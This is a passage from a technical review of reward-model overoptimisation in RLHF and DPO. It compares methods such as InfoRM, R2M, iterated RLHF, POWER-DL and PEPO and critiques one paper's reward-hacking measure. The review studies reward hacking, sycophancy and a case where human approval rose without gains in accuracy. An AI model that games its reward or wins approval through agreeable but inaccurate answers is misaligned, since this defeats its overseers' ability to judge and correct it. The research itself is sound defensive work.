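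In simulated runs with a 1.4-billion-parameter InfoRM proxy, gold reward kept rising with the proxy reward, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Gold reward fell when the proxy was an ordinary reward model. Miao and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on Anthropic's preference data and had GPT-4 compare the answers. On requests for help, InfoRM's policy won 54.5% of comparisons against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 12.0%. It won 43.1% and lost 23.8% against one trained with an uncertainty-weighted ensemble. An ensemble of InfoRM models did better than an ordinary ensemble, so InfoRM and ensembling probably correct partly different errors.

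The filter can remove weak chance correlations, but it will probably not remove labellers' real preferences, such as a preference for agreeable answers, because these help predict their choices. The largest models tested had 7 billion parameters.

InfoRM also provides a warning sign of overoptimisation. Miao and colleagues noticed that overoptimised responses tended to lie far from the starting model's responses in the space of descriptions. They cluster the policy's responses, measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response of the starting model, and add up these distances, weighted by cluster size. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the total jumped between steps 600 and 700. A developer could use that jump to decide when to stop training, without needing a gold reward.

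But this index measures novelty rather than quality, so a policy that learned a better way of answering could also trigger it. The researchers identified overoptimised responses by asking GPT-4 to look for known symptoms, such as excessive caution and repetition. They have therefore not shown that the index detects failures that GPT-4 judges to be good responses.

### A reward model that follows the policy

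A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those the model was trained on. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to keep the reward model up to date without new labels. Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's hidden states into the last part of the reward model. They had found that responses with similar hidden states tended to receive similar scores and the same preference label.

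After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats them as a new preference pair. It updates only the scoring layer and the component that reads the hidden states, so this adds little computation. The loss also includes a term that spreads the scores apart, because responses become more alike late in training and an ordinary reward model then scores them almost equally.

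Adding R2M to RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to GRPO, raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by between 5.2% and 8.0% and the length-controlled win rate by between 2.9% and 6.1%. On Reddit summaries, the gain was 6.3%.

The weakness is that the new pairs are labelled with the reward model's own rankings. If the model wrongly gives a response the top score, the update makes it more confident in that error. Hidden states may help the model apply what it has already learned to unfamiliar responses, but they don't supply human judgments of those responses.

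### Fresh labels

Collecting new human judgements does provide that information. In iterated RLHF, developers gather preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model, optimise against it and repeat. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning law to predict the benefit. Suppose a policy covers a total distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If *a* and *b* stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (*d*/*k*)(*a* − *b* log(*d*/*k*)), and all the rounds together gain

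$$d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. With the earlier made-up coefficients, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the gain from one round peaks at 1.79, at a distance of 4.48. If the policy covers the same distance in two rounds, it gains another 1.24. A third round adds 0.73 and a fourth 0.52.

The formula also implies, less plausibly, that gold reward can grow without limit: if the policy reaches the peak in every round, each round adds another 1.79. At some point *a* must fall, because there is less left to improve.

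In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a simulated judge. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 prompts and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very small KL penalty. Most results are averages over eight random seeds.

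After one round of RLHF, gold reward collapsed once KL divergence passed about 200 nats, falling below its starting level. After four rounds that each restarted from the supervised model, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. This held when each reward model was trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, so the improvement came partly from fresher labels and not only from having more of them. Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained with every design.

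This is only a loose test of the prediction. The gains diminish roughly as log *k* implies, but the most successful runs returned to the supervised model at the start of every round, whereas the formula describes rounds that each continue from the last. The runs that did continue from the previous policy overoptimised in the early rounds and never recovered, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of randomness in the policy, which leaves later rounds with little to select from. A compromise that started each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies improved steadily, but could not rescue the worst runs.

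Reusing old reward models worked less well than reusing old data. With 70-million-parameter proxy reward models, averaging the models from all rounds did about as well as using the latest one alone. Combining models helped more with the larger proxies.

Retraining works best if a developer stops each round before the policy has gone far wrong, or discards that policy and keeps only the labels for its outputs. With human labellers, each round also requires new judgements, which still contain any mistakes the labellers make.

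### Pessimism in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to combine or retrain, so researchers have changed the loss. Many of the changes rely on pessimism, the principle of discounting responses about which the data contain little evidence. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two ways scarce data can skew DPO.

- **A bad response wins by luck.** If it is one point worse than its rival, it still wins 27% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. If the dataset compares it only once and it wins, DPO makes it more likely.
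- **A good response loses by luck.** If the reference model already favours this response, DPO can make the policy worse than it was before training.

They prove that both can happen to DPO, IPO and several other methods, using examples with only three responses. With at least about 10% probability, the trained policy falls short of the best available one by more than 0.15 (in the first case) or 0.1 (in the second) on a reward scale from 0 to 1. In the first case, no choice of beta prevents this for DPO. Staying close to the reference model isn't enough, because the KL penalty doesn't account for how much evidence there is for each response.

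POWER, their remedy for lucky wins, maximises the policy's performance under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. In practice, this becomes a preference loss on the average log-probability per token, plus a supervised term on the preferred responses. A second component, dynamic labels, protects against lucky losses. The label on each pair starts at 1 and gradually moves towards the policy's current preference. Once the label matches that preference, the pair no longer changes the policy. In the theoretical analysis, rarely compared pairs lose their influence before they change the policy much, while frequently compared pairs keep theirs long enough to be learned.

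Real datasets fit this theory poorly because almost every pair of long responses appears only once. Any distinction between well-covered and poorly covered pairs must therefore come from how the network generalises across similar pairs.

Rashidinejad and Tian tested the full method, POWER-DL, on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, alongside the best result from 12 other methods.

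| Prompts and source of responses | DPO (%) | Best other method (%) | POWER-DL (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2, other models | 18.5 | 26.2 | 31.5 |
| HelpSteer2, the starting model | 40.9 | 43.2 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback, other models | 22.5 | 24.4 | 27.0 |
| UltraFeedback, the starting model | 44.2 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

The headline gain of 13.0 points over DPO comes from the first row. In the other rows the gain is between 4.5 and 6.3 points, and the lead over the best alternative is between 2.6 and 5.3 points in all four. The largest gain came with only about 7,000 pairs written by other models, where chance should harm training most. That fits the theory, but the starting model in that row was also much weaker than in the rows where the model wrote its own responses. POWER-DL also kept or improved scores on GSM8K, whereas DPO lowered them in some settings. These results compare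 finished models, so they don't show whether POWER-DL's quality would eventually fall under stronger optimisation.

The same experiment shows that a method with a theoretical guarantee against overoptimisation can still perform poorly. χPO, one of the 12 alternatives, has such a guarantee and penalises drift more heavily than DPO. The guarantee assumes that the starting model wrote the responses, which is often untrue of public datasets. When the starting model had written them, χPO did as well as DPO or slightly better. When other models had written them, it scored 11.1% and 13.2%, far below DPO.

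### A guarantee without that assumption

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, remove this assumption by bringing ensembles to DPO. Their method, PEPO, divides the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains one policy on each, using small add-on modules instead of full copies of the model. It then gives each response a probability proportional to

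$$\min_{\ell}\; \pi_\ell(y \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)},$$

where π_ℓ is the policy trained on subset ℓ and ζ_ℓ(*x*) is a correction that puts the policies on a common scale for each prompt. This is worst-case optimisation applied to implicit rewards. A lucky win affects only the policy whose subset contains it, so the minimum comes from another policy that never saw that label.

Computing these probabilities for every possible response is infeasible, but PEPO can still sample from them. It draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much less likely the response is under the least favourable policy. Sampling takes more attempts on prompts where the policies disagree. A version that needs less computation applies the minimum to one token at a time.

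The guarantee is roughly that PEPO can match any policy whose responses the data cover well. The comparable result for ordinary DPO requires good coverage of every policy it might learn. Barla and colleagues prove the PEPO guarantee for a finite list of prompts and responses, without the shared parameters of a neural network. They also report that PEPO consistently improved on DPO with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and performed well with a 34-billion-parameter model.

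PEPO needs more computation to generate answers, because several policies must evaluate each response. It also has the limitation that Eisenstein and colleagues found in RLHF. All the policies start from the same reference model, and if the labellers share a bias, every subset of the preference data contains it.

### Whether caution can backfire

Developers often follow DPO with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this second stage caused more reward hacking when the policy had stayed closer to its reference model during DPO, the opposite of what one would expect. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at betas of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where a higher beta keeps the policy closer to the reference. They then optimised each version against three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models while tracking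 accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of reward-hacking damage rose with beta, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

The evidence for this claim is thin. The paper tested only three values of beta on one family of models, and it gives no error bars. Three results in random order would show this pattern one time in six. The strength of the KL penalty in the later training also depended on beta, so the runs differed in more than their starting points.

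The damage score itself is a bigger problem. It divides proxy reward and accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and adds up only the positive differences. For most of the training the difference was negative and so was not counted. A negative difference means that proxy reward had grown less than accuracy, which is the reverse of reward hacking. At the lowest beta, the difference reached about −3 million. A number that large must come from dividing by a starting value near zero, and it could even reflect an improvement in accuracy from almost nothing.

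The proposed explanation also fails. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high beta makes the policy less random and therefore easier to push into the reward models' blind spots. But the proof in their appendix shows that randomness increases with beta, and the three policies they measured were almost equally random. The policies' responses also moved closer to the reward models' training data as beta rose. The reward models did disagree slightly more about the high-beta policies' responses, and that observation still stands.

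The experiment varied only DPO's beta, so even a solid result would not be evidence against POWER-DL or PEPO, which guard in other ways against errors on responses that the preference data covers poorly. But guarding against gaps in one set of preference data does not necessarily protect a policy from errors in a different reward model, so the experiment does give reason to ask whether POWER-DL and PEPO would.

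### Unavoidable or manageable

Lambert's textbook treats overoptimisation as unavoidable when training optimises a learned reward. Experiments strongly support this view. Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation with almost every reward model they tried, whatever its size. It also appeared in 2020 experiments with human judges, and later with DPO. Models trained against ensembles of separately pretrained reward models still produced answers full of lists. Four rounds of fresh labels still left some overoptimisation, which led Wolf and colleagues to conclude that it cannot be eliminated completely.

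Strong optimisation does not always reduce answer quality. Mathematically, if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, more optimisation never makes answers worse. Some experiments also found no decline within the range they tested, including those with InfoRM, with cautious ensembles and a small KL penalty, and with IPO on the largest Pythia model. A decline could still appear with more steps or samples than these experiments used.

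The opposing view is that developers can live with the problem if they stop optimising in time and improve their data. Gao and colleagues' fitted curve is quite flat near the top, so a developer doesn't need to find the peak exactly. A KL penalty, which acts much like early stopping, makes it easier to stop near the peak. Staying close to the reference model even limits errors that labellers share. In the earlier sycophancy example, raising beta from 0.1 to 1 would cut the share of agreeable answers from 92% to 56%.

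Good evidence also supports changing the training data, including results from CHES filtering, mixing pretraining text into PPO, and widening the contrast within Olmo 3's preference pairs.

Stopping training in time requires a measure of quality that the policy has not learned to exploit. Barla and colleagues reject validation loss as such a measure. Human judgement is better, but in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval rose while accuracy hardly changed, so a developer looking only at the approval rate would have had no reason to stop.
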